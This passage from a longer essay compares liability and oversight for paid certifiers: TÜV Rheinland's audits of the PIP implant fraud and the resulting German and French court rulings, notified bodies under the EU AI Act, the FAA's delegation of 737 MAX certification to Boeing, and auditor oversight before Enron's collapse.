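None of this is law. MBIE's *Building Amendment Bill introduced to support faster, fairer building system* (2026) invited submissions until 15 November, but Parliament was due to dissolve on 1 October for a general election on 7 November. News Wire's *Parliament rises for the 2026 election with 60 bills unfinished* (2026) counted 25 bills still with select committees, including this one, which had been there since July. Unfinished bills lapse at dissolution, as the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reminded officials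 before the previous election, although the new House can vote to revive them. At the end of November the parties were still negotiating over who would govern, and Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, thought a government unlikely before the new year. Until a new House revives and passes the bill, a council found partly at fault for a leaky home can still have to pay the builder's and certifier's shares as well as its own.

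## Breast implants and TÜV Rheinland: whether victims can sue the certifier

When a New Zealand certifier closed, homeowners could sometimes recover their losses from a council. Women with breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had no equivalent body to claim from. PIP went into liquidation on 30 March 2010, two weeks after government inspectors found that it had been filling implants with the wrong silicone. Its insurance covered harm in France only, and Neumann explains in *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz“* that the EU's Court of Justice did not consider that limit unlawful discrimination. The women's lawyers therefore turned to TÜV Rheinland, the large German testing company that had certified PIP's quality system since 1997. TÜV had money and was legally required to carry liability insurance, but it had no contract with any of the women.

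### One certificate for the whole EU market

In the European Union, a manufacturer of a higher-risk product usually needs a certificate from a notified body, so called because the member state that designates it must notify the European Commission and the other member states. The body is normally a private company, and the manufacturer chooses and pays it. The certificate lets the manufacturer put the CE mark on its product and sell it in every member state without another regulator's approval. TÜV answered to German authorities for its judgment of a breast implant factory near Toulon, on which women across Europe depended.

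Manufacturers pay the body that checks them, and they can choose one in another country. According to the reinsurer Gen Re, critics complain that a manufacturer turned down by one body can try others until one agrees.

A 1993 EU directive let manufacturers of the riskiest devices, known as Class III, choose a route called full quality assurance. The notified body examined the product's design on paper and then audited the quality system, the documented procedures meant to make every implant match the design. This was a management-based rule of the kind May described, so an auditor could follow it for years without cutting open an implant.

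### What the auditors saw and what they missed

The design that PIP submitted for its silicone implants named a medical gel from a supplier called NuSil. PIP filed the papers on 25 February 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into Class III, and TÜV issued the design certificate 19 days later. By then, according to the criminal investigation summarised in the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), PIP had been using an unapproved gel for more than a year. (The Cour de cassation is France's highest civil court.)

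TÜV made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all of them announced, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*. It never ordered an inspection of the devices. PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel when they heard an audit was coming, and they deleted purchases of it from the company's computerised records.

They did not, however, falsify the records of the NuSil gel, which showed purchases dropping sharply from 2002. In 2004 PIP bought no NuSil gel, yet it made about 20,000 of the implants that were supposed to contain it, as many as in the previous three years together. Anyone who compared the two figures would have known that PIP was putting something else in the implants.

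Inspectors from the French medical safety agency found the other gel during a visit on 16 and 17 March 2010. Because the gel was an irritant and the implants might rupture early, the French health ministry advised women to have them removed as a precaution. In 2013, a criminal court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison. In 2016, an appeal court upheld the convictions of the company's managers for fraud and aggravated deception.

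PIP sold nearly a million defective implants between 2001 and 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP la Cour de cassation ordonne un nouveau procès*. The French medical newspaper counted about 30,000 affected women in France, more than 18,000 of whom had had implants removed. The Belgian broadcaster BRF put the number in Germany at about 5,000. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP le TGI de Paris écarte la responsabilité du certificateur TÜV* gives the usual worldwide estimate of 300,000 women. That is hard to reconcile with a million implants, which at two each would mean about half a million women. By then the French agency had recorded more than 7,500 ruptures.

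### Elisabeth Schmitt's case

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court thought certification served only to get products onto the market, not to protect patients. It considered announced visits sufficient when nothing looked suspicious, and it worried that letting outsiders claim under TÜV's contract with PIP would extend TÜV's liability indefinitely.

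The outcome depended on what EU law required of a notified body, so in 2015 the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, referred that question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Advocate General Eleanor Sharpston, who gave the court an independent opinion before it ruled, advised that notified bodies could be liable to patients. The court's press release, *Schlussanträge der Generalanwältin in der Rechtssache C-219/15* (2016), summarises her view.

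In February 2017 the judges held that a notified body had no general duty to visit unannounced, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But the directive gave it the power to do all of these things, and its discretion over when to use them was limited. It had to act "with all due diligence", and once there was evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take every step necessary to find out whether the certificate could remain in force.

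The Court of Justice also held, contrary to the German appeal court, that a notified body's work was meant to protect the people who end up using the devices, but it left compensation to national law. It relied partly on *Paul*, a 2004 case in which depositors at a failed German bank had tried to hold the public banking supervisor responsible. The court had said in that case that a directive could impose supervisory duties to protect people without entitling them to anything when the supervision failed. It now applied the same reasoning to a private company working for a fee.

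The judges also held that the directive's requirement that notified bodies carry liability insurance did not by itself give patients a right to claim. This is the least convincing part of the judgment. A manufacturer might sue if it is refused a certificate, but it has little reason to sue a certifier for being too lenient. If patients cannot sue either, it is hard to see whom the insurance was meant to protect when a body certifies a dangerous device.

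Four months later, Germany's Bundesgerichtshof applied the Luxembourg court's answer and dismissed Schmitt's appeal (*Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie*, 2017). The lower courts had found nothing that should have made TÜV suspicious, so TÜV had never had a duty to investigate further.

German law sometimes extends a contract's protection to outsiders it was plainly meant to benefit. In another patient's claim, the Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020) ruled that women with PIP implants could not rely on this rule. It left open a claim in tort, under which someone who breaks a law intended to protect individuals must compensate them. A claimant would still have to prove that TÜV had broken a duty, which Schmitt had been unable to do.

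### Ten years in the French courts

French courts repeatedly changed their position on whether TÜV was liable. In November 2013 the commercial court in Toulon held that TÜV had neglected its duties of checking and vigilance, and ordered it to make interim payments to 1,700 women. TÜV paid them €5.8 million, about €3,400 each, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP le certificateur TÜV n'a pas commis de faute*. In 2015 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found that TÜV had done nothing wrong. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP le certificateur TÜV mis hors de cause* reported that, according to people close to the company, the women technically had to return the money, though nobody had yet decided whether to ask for it.

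The Cour de cassation overturned the Aix decision in October 2018 and ordered a new trial in Paris. Three appeal courts then ruled in separate cases in 2021. Versailles sided with TÜV in January. In February the Cour d'appel (2021) in Aix, hearing a different and much larger claim, became the first appeal court to hold TÜV liable and awarded €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). The Paris Cour d'appel (2021) followed in May with interim awards of €3,000 to €6,000 for distress and anxiety.

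TÜV had a serious defence. It argued that matching gel purchases to production was complex accounting, because an auditor would have had to pick one gel out of many raw materials, isolate one type of implant, and allow for stocks and cancelled orders. TÜV said that nobody would do that without a reason and that it had none, since the rupture rate of PIP's silicone implants between 2002 and 2007 was about 0.04 per cent, in line with other manufacturers' rates.

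In May 2023 the Cour de cassation rejected this defence. TÜV's auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department during audits between 2004 and 2009, and had told criminal investigators that raw material supplies were one of the first things they verified. A year without any purchases of the only authorised gel was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. Such a visit would inevitably have exposed the fraud, as would simply asking NuSil about its deliveries.

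The Cour de cassation decided several related cases on the same day. In *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), it also criticised the auditors from TÜV's French subsidiary. They had noted significant and recurring departures from PIP's approved system, but played them down, recommended keeping the certificate, and grown steadily closer to PIP. The court allowed claims from women outside the EU, because the CE mark inspires confidence there too. It also allowed women whose implants had not ruptured to claim for anxiety.

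The dispute then turned to when TÜV became liable. Aix had held it liable for the whole period from April 2001, before the fraud began. Paris had decided that TÜV need not have made an unannounced visit until September 2006, nearly two years after the gap in the 2004 purchases should have prompted one. The Cour de cassation found that each court had contradicted its own findings, and it sent the Aix case to Lyon to settle what TÜV owed. In its rulings of January and June 2024, the Cour de cassation again accepted that the certifier could be liable, as Bandon-Tourret and Clarac report in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*. The next edition, Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), still cites both rulings.

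### Why the same audits led to different answers

The highest courts of both countries applied the Schmitt judgment, so EU law cannot explain the difference. One explanation is national law, which the judgment left to govern liability. The French civil code has a single broad rule that anyone whose fault causes damage must repair it, so a French court could directly consider whether TÜV had been careless and whether that had harmed the women. Under German law, a claimant must first establish a narrower basis for her claim, such as a contract that covers her or a statute written to protect her.

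The courts also worked from different facts. According to the record in Schmitt's case in Germany, TÜV had never inspected PIP's business records and so had received no warning. The French criminal file showed that TÜV's auditors had gone through the purchasing department, where the material in front of them contained a warning.

Under the Court of Justice's ruling, a certifier must act on evidence of a problem but has no general duty to search for it. This is a weakness, because if a court counts only what the certifier actually noticed, a careless audit protects the certifier better than a thorough one. The French judges largely avoided this difficulty by asking what a competent auditor would have noticed in the records.

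### The Nicholas H and the Erika

Ship certification had already divided courts in a similar way. Shipowners pay private classification societies to survey their ships, and insurers and cargo owners rely on the results. In 1986 the *Nicholas H*, a ship carrying lead and zinc, developed cracks in its hull and anchored off Puerto Rico. A surveyor from the Japanese society NKK first called for permanent repairs, but when the shipowner objected, he let the ship sail with temporary welding. The ship sank within days, along with cargo worth about $6 million. The law capped the shipowner's liability, so the cargo owners recovered only about $500,000 from the shipowner and sued NKK for the rest. In 1995 the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, held by four to one that NKK owed them no duty of care, even assuming that its surveyor had been careless.

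The tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled roughly 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The Italian classification society RINA had certified the ship and, a few weeks earlier, had let it keep trading although a surveyor had noted corrosion. In 2008 a Paris criminal court convicted RINA of pollution, together with the ship's owner, its manager and the oil company Total. Higher courts upheld the convictions twice, the second time in 2012, and RINA shared liability for damages of about €200 million. RINA had claimed the immunity of Malta, where the ship was registered, because it also issued safety certificates on Malta's behalf. The French courts rejected that claim.

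### Should certifiers be immune?

Lord Steyn, who gave the leading speech in the *Nicholas H*, thought that liability would make classification societies defensive, and that they might refuse to survey the ships that most needed it. He was also concerned about duplicated costs, because cargo owners already insured their goods and shipowners already insured their liability. If societies had to insure against the same losses, everyone would pay for a third policy and for the legal work of deciding which insurer was liable.

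This argument is good for cargo but much weaker for implants. The traders who lost the lead and zinc could insure it for its full value, and they had shipped it under international rules that limited what they could recover. Patients do not normally buy insurance against a fraudulent manufacturer, and none of these women had agreed to any limit on PIP's liability. PIP had no cover outside France, so for women there the certifier's policy might be the only one available rather than a duplicate.

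The fear that certifiers will refuse risky work deserves to be taken more seriously, especially since certifiers with clean records in New Zealand had to close when insurers refused to cover them. But certifiers are sometimes supposed to refuse. If no competent body will certify an implant, it probably should not be on sale, although a useful device with few buyers could disappear for the same reason. TÜV Rheinland stayed in the business throughout the litigation and won designation again under stricter rules, though a small firm might well have given up.

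Holding certifiers liable for carelessness also demands less of them than people sometimes suggest. The French courts held TÜV responsible for overlooking a year in which PIP apparently made 20,000 implants without buying the raw material, not for failing to detect a perfect fraud. The stronger objection is that liability can be disproportionate, since a certifier that earns modest audit fees can end up paying for its client's crime. A cap on damages, like the one shipowners have, would address that more directly than immunity and still give certifiers a reason to check purchase records.

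### Stricter rules, then a queue

In 2013 the European Commission issued a recommendation on how notified bodies should carry out unannounced audits. The directive had allowed such visits for two decades, but the Commission had to explain the practicalities because no established practice existed. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which began to apply in 2021, made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years, in addition to annual audits.

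The regulation also stopped national authorities from deciding alone whether a company becomes a notified body. A joint team with at least one expert from the Commission and one from another member state now assesses the applicant, which makes it harder for a lenient authority to admit a weak certifier to the whole market. The regulation originally required a complete reassessment three years after notification. Medtech Insight's *European Commission Proposal To Free Up Notified Body Time* reports a later plan to extend this to five years.

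The best evidence of the regulation's effects concerns delay. Existing devices needed new certificates from bodies that also had to requalify, and there were too few bodies to do the work. The French device industry's association, Snitem (2025), counted 5,611 certificates by June 2024 out of nearly 25,000 expected. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* attributes several deadline extensions to these bottlenecks. It is much harder to tell whether patients are safer, because frauds like PIP's are rare and a few years without another one is weak evidence that they are.

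In December 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing the rules to allow remote audits, make audits less frequent and limit unannounced ones, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR*. Certificates would generally no longer expire after five years, although the UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum* notes that risk-based reviews would continue. EU legislators were still considering the proposal in March 2026, according to *Medical devices simplifying the rules* (2026). There is a real case for saving auditors' time, given the queue. But PIP's staff deceived TÜV by preparing for visits they knew about, and a remote audit would probably be even easier to prepare for.

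### Notified bodies for AI

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the same design for some of the systems it classes as high-risk. One group is AI that is, or is built into, a product already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as a medical device, toy or lift. These systems go through the assessment the product law requires. If a device needs a notified body, that body must also check the AI. If the product law lets a manufacturer assess itself by following official technical standards, it may still do so as long as it also follows standards covering all of the Act's requirements for the AI.

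The other group is sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants, marking exams or deciding who can have a loan. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, nearly always assesses itself. The exception is biometrics, which includes identifying people remotely, sorting them by physical traits and recognising their emotions. A biometrics provider can assess itself only if it has fully applied official standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body, and a public authority fills that role for systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the Act with the latest changes marked. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, do not need a notified body's certificate, and the Commission supervises their developers directly.

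The AI Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. They must carry liability insurance unless the state accepts liability or does the assessment itself. The 1993 directive had a very similar insurance rule, but the Court of Justice did not think it settled whether patients could sue. The AI Act also leaves open whether an injured person can claim from a notified body. A court would probably leave that question to national law, as the Court of Justice did in Schmitt's case, so the answer could again depend on whether the claim was brought in Germany or France.

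In one respect the Act goes further than TÜV's audits did. The notified body can examine training data where relevant, and it must run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can get access to the trained model only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a revision adopted in July 2026, changes who chooses the certifier in a small number of cases. The Commission's AI Office now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with several exceptions, and systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. When such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission chooses the notified body and can end the arrangement immediately if the work is inadequate. The provider still pays the body directly. Having the Commission choose removes the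 incentive to shop around for a lenient certifier, but few systems outside biometrics are likely to qualify.

The same revision postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply to the sensitive uses from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and to AI in products from 2 August 2028, twelve months later than planned. Systems of a type already on the market by then will mostly be exempt until their design changes significantly. Bodies that already certify products may assess the AI in them for now, if their national authority has checked their independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Team-NB, the association of medical-device notified bodies, warned in *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that designation might not begin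 until early 2027. That would leave less than two years for certifiers to be approved and to assess the devices.

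## Boeing and the FAA: certification delegated to the manufacturer

TÜV Rheinland was at least a separate company from the manufacturer it certified. In the United States, Boeing's own engineers decide whether much of a new Boeing aircraft meets federal safety rules. They do this on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation.

The FAA issues a type certificate to approve the design of a model and an airworthiness certificate to confirm that a particular aircraft matches that design and is safe to fly. The manufacturer has to show that it complies with the rules, and the FAA has to find that it does. Congress allows the agency to delegate such findings to qualified people outside government, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years.

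### Who appoints the FAA's representatives

Until 2005 the FAA appointed individual engineers to act for it. Some were independent consultants and others worked for manufacturers, but each dealt regularly with an FAA official who oversaw the work. A rule adopted that year created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which the agency finished introducing four years later. Under ODA the FAA authorises a company, and an experienced company such as Boeing then selects, manages and pays the employees who make the findings. Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees, then called authorized representatives.

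The fullest account of how this worked is the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. ODA put Boeing managers between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly because the specialists had been getting too many questions. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, but that this check no longer existed.

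The FAA meant to delegate routine, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, reports that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 people, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing model.

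### How MCAS got through certification

The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing gave it larger engines to compete with Airbus's A320neo and applied for an amended type certificate, so the review focused on what had changed. The engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions, and Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

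Two sensors on the fuselage measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, but MCAS used the reading from only one. If that reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

Boeing had a financial reason to make MCAS seem unimportant. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

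In June 2013 Boeing employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system, and an authorized representative agreed. Boeing later told the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee that the team had simply decided to keep the name MCAS, but the minutes show that the name was for internal use. Neither Boeing nor the FAA classified MCAS as critical to safety, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny.

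Boeing's representatives also knew of several more specific problems:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four representatives knew about the test.
- In 2015 a representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. Boeing kept the single-sensor design.
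- In June 2016 a representative raised concerns after MCAS repeatedly worked against the pilot on a test flight. Boeing made minor adjustments and decided that the aircraft had not really violated any requirement.
- In 2017 Boeing discovered that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet. A representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020.

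As far as the committee could establish, none of these representatives told the FAA. The rules often did not specifically require them to report concerns.

In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speeds. Within hours it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. FAA officials agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

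Boeing's silence only partly explains the FAA's ignorance of the changes. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG), which audits the FAA, found that government staff involved in flight testing had heard about them, but according to Courthouse News, the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft had not. A later DOT OIG audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process.

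The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, soon after Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS. The pilots counteracted it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

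### Pressure on both sides

In November 2016, at the height of the certification work, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives. Of those who replied, 39 per cent perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee got the results from a whistleblower. Two senior managers of the MAX programme said they had known about the survey but did not regard undue pressure as a significant problem.

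The survey cannot show how many findings the pressure changed, but other evidence suggests the pressure was real. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure. Boeing later paid $1.21 million to settle two FAA cases. According to HSToday, both cases alleged pressure on representatives or interference with their work.

FAA employees also felt pressure. In a survey of the agency's safety staff in 2019 and 2020, 56 per cent of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought that outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond. But the committee also found cases of FAA managers overruling their own specialists and siding with Boeing, including over the rudder cables on the MAX and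 lightning protection on the 787. Moving work from Boeing's representatives back to FAA engineers would not have helped much if FAA managers then overruled those engineers.

### The case for delegation

The FAA delegates because it has far too few engineers to check every part of every aircraft, and because the people who best understand a new flight-control system usually work for the company that designed it. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate for the same reasons. Even if the FAA made every finding itself, it would still rely heavily on Boeing's data and explanations.

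Supporters also point to aviation's safety record. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had one passenger death. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told foreign regulators in May 2019 that the figure covered 90 million flights. That is a very good record, and ODA was in force for nearly all of those years. But the figure counts only US airlines, so it leaves out the 346 people who had just died in American-designed aircraft flown by Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines. Pilots, airlines and air traffic controllers also contributed to the record, and many of the aircraft flying in those years had designs the FAA approved before ODA existed.

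Republicans on the House committee called its report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Two of their leaders stressed that the FAA had followed its certification process, which the inspector general confirmed. This partly defends the individual officials, but not the process, which had approved a model that crashed twice in five months.

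Unions representing FAA staff warned about delegated certification in February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX. They thought it went against human nature to expect a company with a large financial incentive to always judge itself correctly. They also expected audits after certification to miss dangerous features that an early check would have caught.

The history of MCAS only partly supports the unions. Boeing's representatives noticed the single sensor and the repeated activation years before the crashes, so they had the inside knowledge that justifies delegation. But colleagues at Boeing answered their concerns, and the FAA never got the chance to disagree. This is a better argument for having the FAA choose the representatives and hear from them directly than for abolishing them. It also supports having the FAA's own engineers review systems like MCAS, as ODA had intended.

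### Boeing's punishment and the families' compensation

Before the crashes, the FAA had used fines to punish Boeing. In 2015 the two reached a settlement covering 13 investigations, some into Boeing's failure to correct known problems. Boeing paid $12 million and faced up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. These sums were small next to its gross profit, which was nearly $20 billion in 2018.

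In the main criminal case, the Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA about MCAS, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing met certain conditions. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion. Airlines received $1.77 billion of this, the government $243.6 million and the victims' families $500 million, or roughly $1.4 million for each person killed.

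Boeing's three-year deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department was two days from expiring when a panel blew off a 737 MAX in January 2024. The department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate compliance programme, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. A federal judge in Texas rejected the plea deal that December, partly because of its process for choosing an independent monitor.

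The department then gave up on a conviction. Under a new agreement in 2025, Boeing promised $1.1 billion in fines, safety spending and further compensation. It could hire its own compliance consultant instead of having a monitor, so Boeing would again choose and pay the person who checked it. In November 2025 the judge dismissed the case at the department's request, although he doubted that this served the public interest. Some of the families appealed, but Boeing entered 2026 without a conviction over the crashes.

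Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737. He had asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the manual, and prosecutors accused him of misleading the agency about the software. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign and that he was a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in March 2022. Whatever Forkner knew, the committee's evidence suggests that knowledge of MCAS was divided within Boeing. None of the engineers formally reported to the MAX's chief project engineer. He approved the redesign but told investigators that he had not known MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

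Congress conducted the most thorough investigation. The House committee held five hearings, obtained about 600,000 pages of records and interviewed senior managers. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, testified in October 2019 and lost his job two months later. Congress could expose what had happened and change the law, but it could not convict anyone or award damages.

Boeing could afford to compensate the victims' families, so they had much less need than the women with PIP implants to establish a certifier's duty of care. In 2021 the company accepted liability for compensation over the Ethiopian crash, and the families who joined the agreement gave up claims for punitive damages. In November 2025 a Chicago jury awarded more than $28 million to the family of one passenger.

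### Why the families could not easily sue the FAA

Few people at the FAA faced consequences. At a Senate hearing in June 2020, members of both parties complained that nobody at the agency had lost a job over the crashes, according to FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems* (2020). The Senate Commerce Committee later found that senior FAA officials might have obstructed the inspector general's review. Steve Dickson resigned as head of the FAA in 2022, but he had taken over in August 2019, after both crashes.

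American law makes it hard to win damages for weak oversight. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the federal government when its employees carelessly injure someone, but it excludes claims about a "discretionary function", meaning a choice that the law leaves to officials' judgment.

The Supreme Court applied this exception to aircraft certification in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984). In 1973 a lavatory fire on a Boeing 707 approaching Paris had killed most of those on board. The airline and the victims' families argued that the government had carelessly certified an aircraft whose waste bin could not contain a fire, although regulations required it to. The FAA and its predecessor relied on manufacturers to comply and only spot-checked their work. The court held unanimously that deciding how much to check, with limited staff and money, was a policy choice that judges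 could not review through a damages claim. The exception also covered employees' decisions about what to inspect under that policy.

This is awkward for delegation, since if the FAA openly decides to inspect very little, it can defend a missed defect as the result of that decision. The court accepted this because judges would otherwise be setting the agency's staffing priorities after each accident.

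*Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) limited the discretionary function exception. A baby had contracted polio from an oral vaccine, and his family alleged that the government had licensed it without receiving test data that the rules required. The Supreme Court let the claim proceed. It held that officials have no discretion to ignore a specific mandatory instruction, and that when they do have a choice, the exception protects that choice only if it involves considerations of public policy.

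A claim over the MAX would therefore need to identify a mandatory rule that the FAA broke. Delegating 79 tasks to Boeing looks much more like the spot-checking in *Varig*, and the inspector general's finding that the FAA followed its process would make *Berkovitz* hard to use. A simpler obstacle for the families is that both aircraft crashed outside the United States, and the act excludes claims arising in a foreign country. Since 2004 the Supreme Court has applied this exclusion to any injury suffered abroad, even if the careless decision was made in Washington.

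### The 2020 reform and the missing bolts

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It reversed part of the 2005 change by requiring the FAA to approve each new representative a manufacturer selects for design work. It also prohibited companies from interfering with their representatives and gave those representatives FAA advisers. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* notes that the FAA can also impose larger penalties on companies that unduly pressure representatives. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA must review a critical system's underlying assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings about that system.

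Boeing still employs the representatives. An expert panel set up under the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation against them, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

By then the accident that restarted the criminal case had exposed a different weakness. On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 after it left Portland, Oregon, though nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair, put it back without the four bolts that should have held it, and left no record of the removal. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's training and supervision and criticised the FAA's oversight.

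An FAA inspector, not a Boeing representative, had issued the airworthiness certificate for the aircraft with the missing bolts. The FAA had taken over final approval of every 737 MAX in 2019, and of every 787 in 2022 because of production problems. This made the inspector independent of Boeing, but the inspector still could not see that bolts were missing behind a finished cabin wall.

After the accident the FAA limited how many 737 MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month, which probably hurt the company more than the earlier fines. The limit had risen from 38 to 47 by the summer of 2026, according to Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA found that both reached similar results, and in July 2026 it gave Boeing back the power to issue the certificates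 for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

Similar results suggest that Boeing was honest at the final check, at least while it knew that the FAA was comparing. They offer less reassurance about faults that neither Boeing nor the FAA can see by that stage. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, argued that his inspectors could now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production. The missing bolts support his argument, provided that the inspectors actually move to the factory floor.

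Boeing never lost its wider authorization to make findings about its own designs. The FAA renewed it in 2022 for three years instead of the five Boeing had wanted, and renewed it again in 2025. Withdrawing it would be drastic, because Boeing is the only American manufacturer of large airliners and the FAA does not have the engineers to take over the work. In October 2026 the agency certified the 737-10, the largest version of the MAX, after years of delay (Holloway, 2026, *FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, clearing way for deliveries*).

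## Company auditors: Enron, Wirecard and the bodies set over auditors

The FAA can hardly do without Boeing, but in 2002 American prosecutors put a similarly important certifier, Arthur Andersen, out of business. Andersen was one of five accountancy firms that audited nearly all the country's large companies, and it had approved the accounts of the energy trader Enron.

In an audit, an outside accountant examines a company's yearly accounts, tests samples of the records behind them and gives an opinion on whether they fairly present the company's finances. American law requires every company listed on a stock exchange to have one. Investors rely on the opinion, but the company pays for it. Auditing is probably the best-known example of this client-pays model.

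### Accountants reviewing accountants

The SEC Historical Society traces the demand for independent oversight of auditors to the 1965 collapse of Westec, a Houston oil and mining company. When members of Congress began considering federal regulation in the 1970s, the profession's trade body offered stricter self-regulation instead. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the stock markets, accepted.

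From 1977, firms that audited listed companies joined a special section of their trade body and submitted to peer review. Other accountants tested whether each firm was following its own quality controls, as the Public Oversight Board's *Annual Report* (2002) describes. The biggest firms reviewed one another, and none ever failed a review. Deloitte gave Andersen a clean report within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy.

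The Public Oversight Board, a small group of prominent outsiders, watched over this system. It could not discipline anyone, and the firms paid for it. In 2000 an investigation found that staff at PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) had broken the rules on auditors' independence more than 8,000 times, mostly by holding prohibited investments. The SEC asked the board to look for similar problems at the other large firms, but the firms' section of the trade body refused to fund the work.

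A new charter then gave the board a budget of $5.2 million. But in January 2002 the SEC's chairman proposed a different system without consulting the board. A few days later, its members voted to dissolve the board, and it closed on 1 May.

### Enron and the end of Andersen

Enron had moved debts and poor investments into partnerships that it treated as independent, although its finance chief ran some of them. In November 2001 it corrected several years of accounts, removing almost $600 million of profit, and by early December it was bankrupt. Its auditor, Andersen, had approved the original accounts. Enron had paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work.

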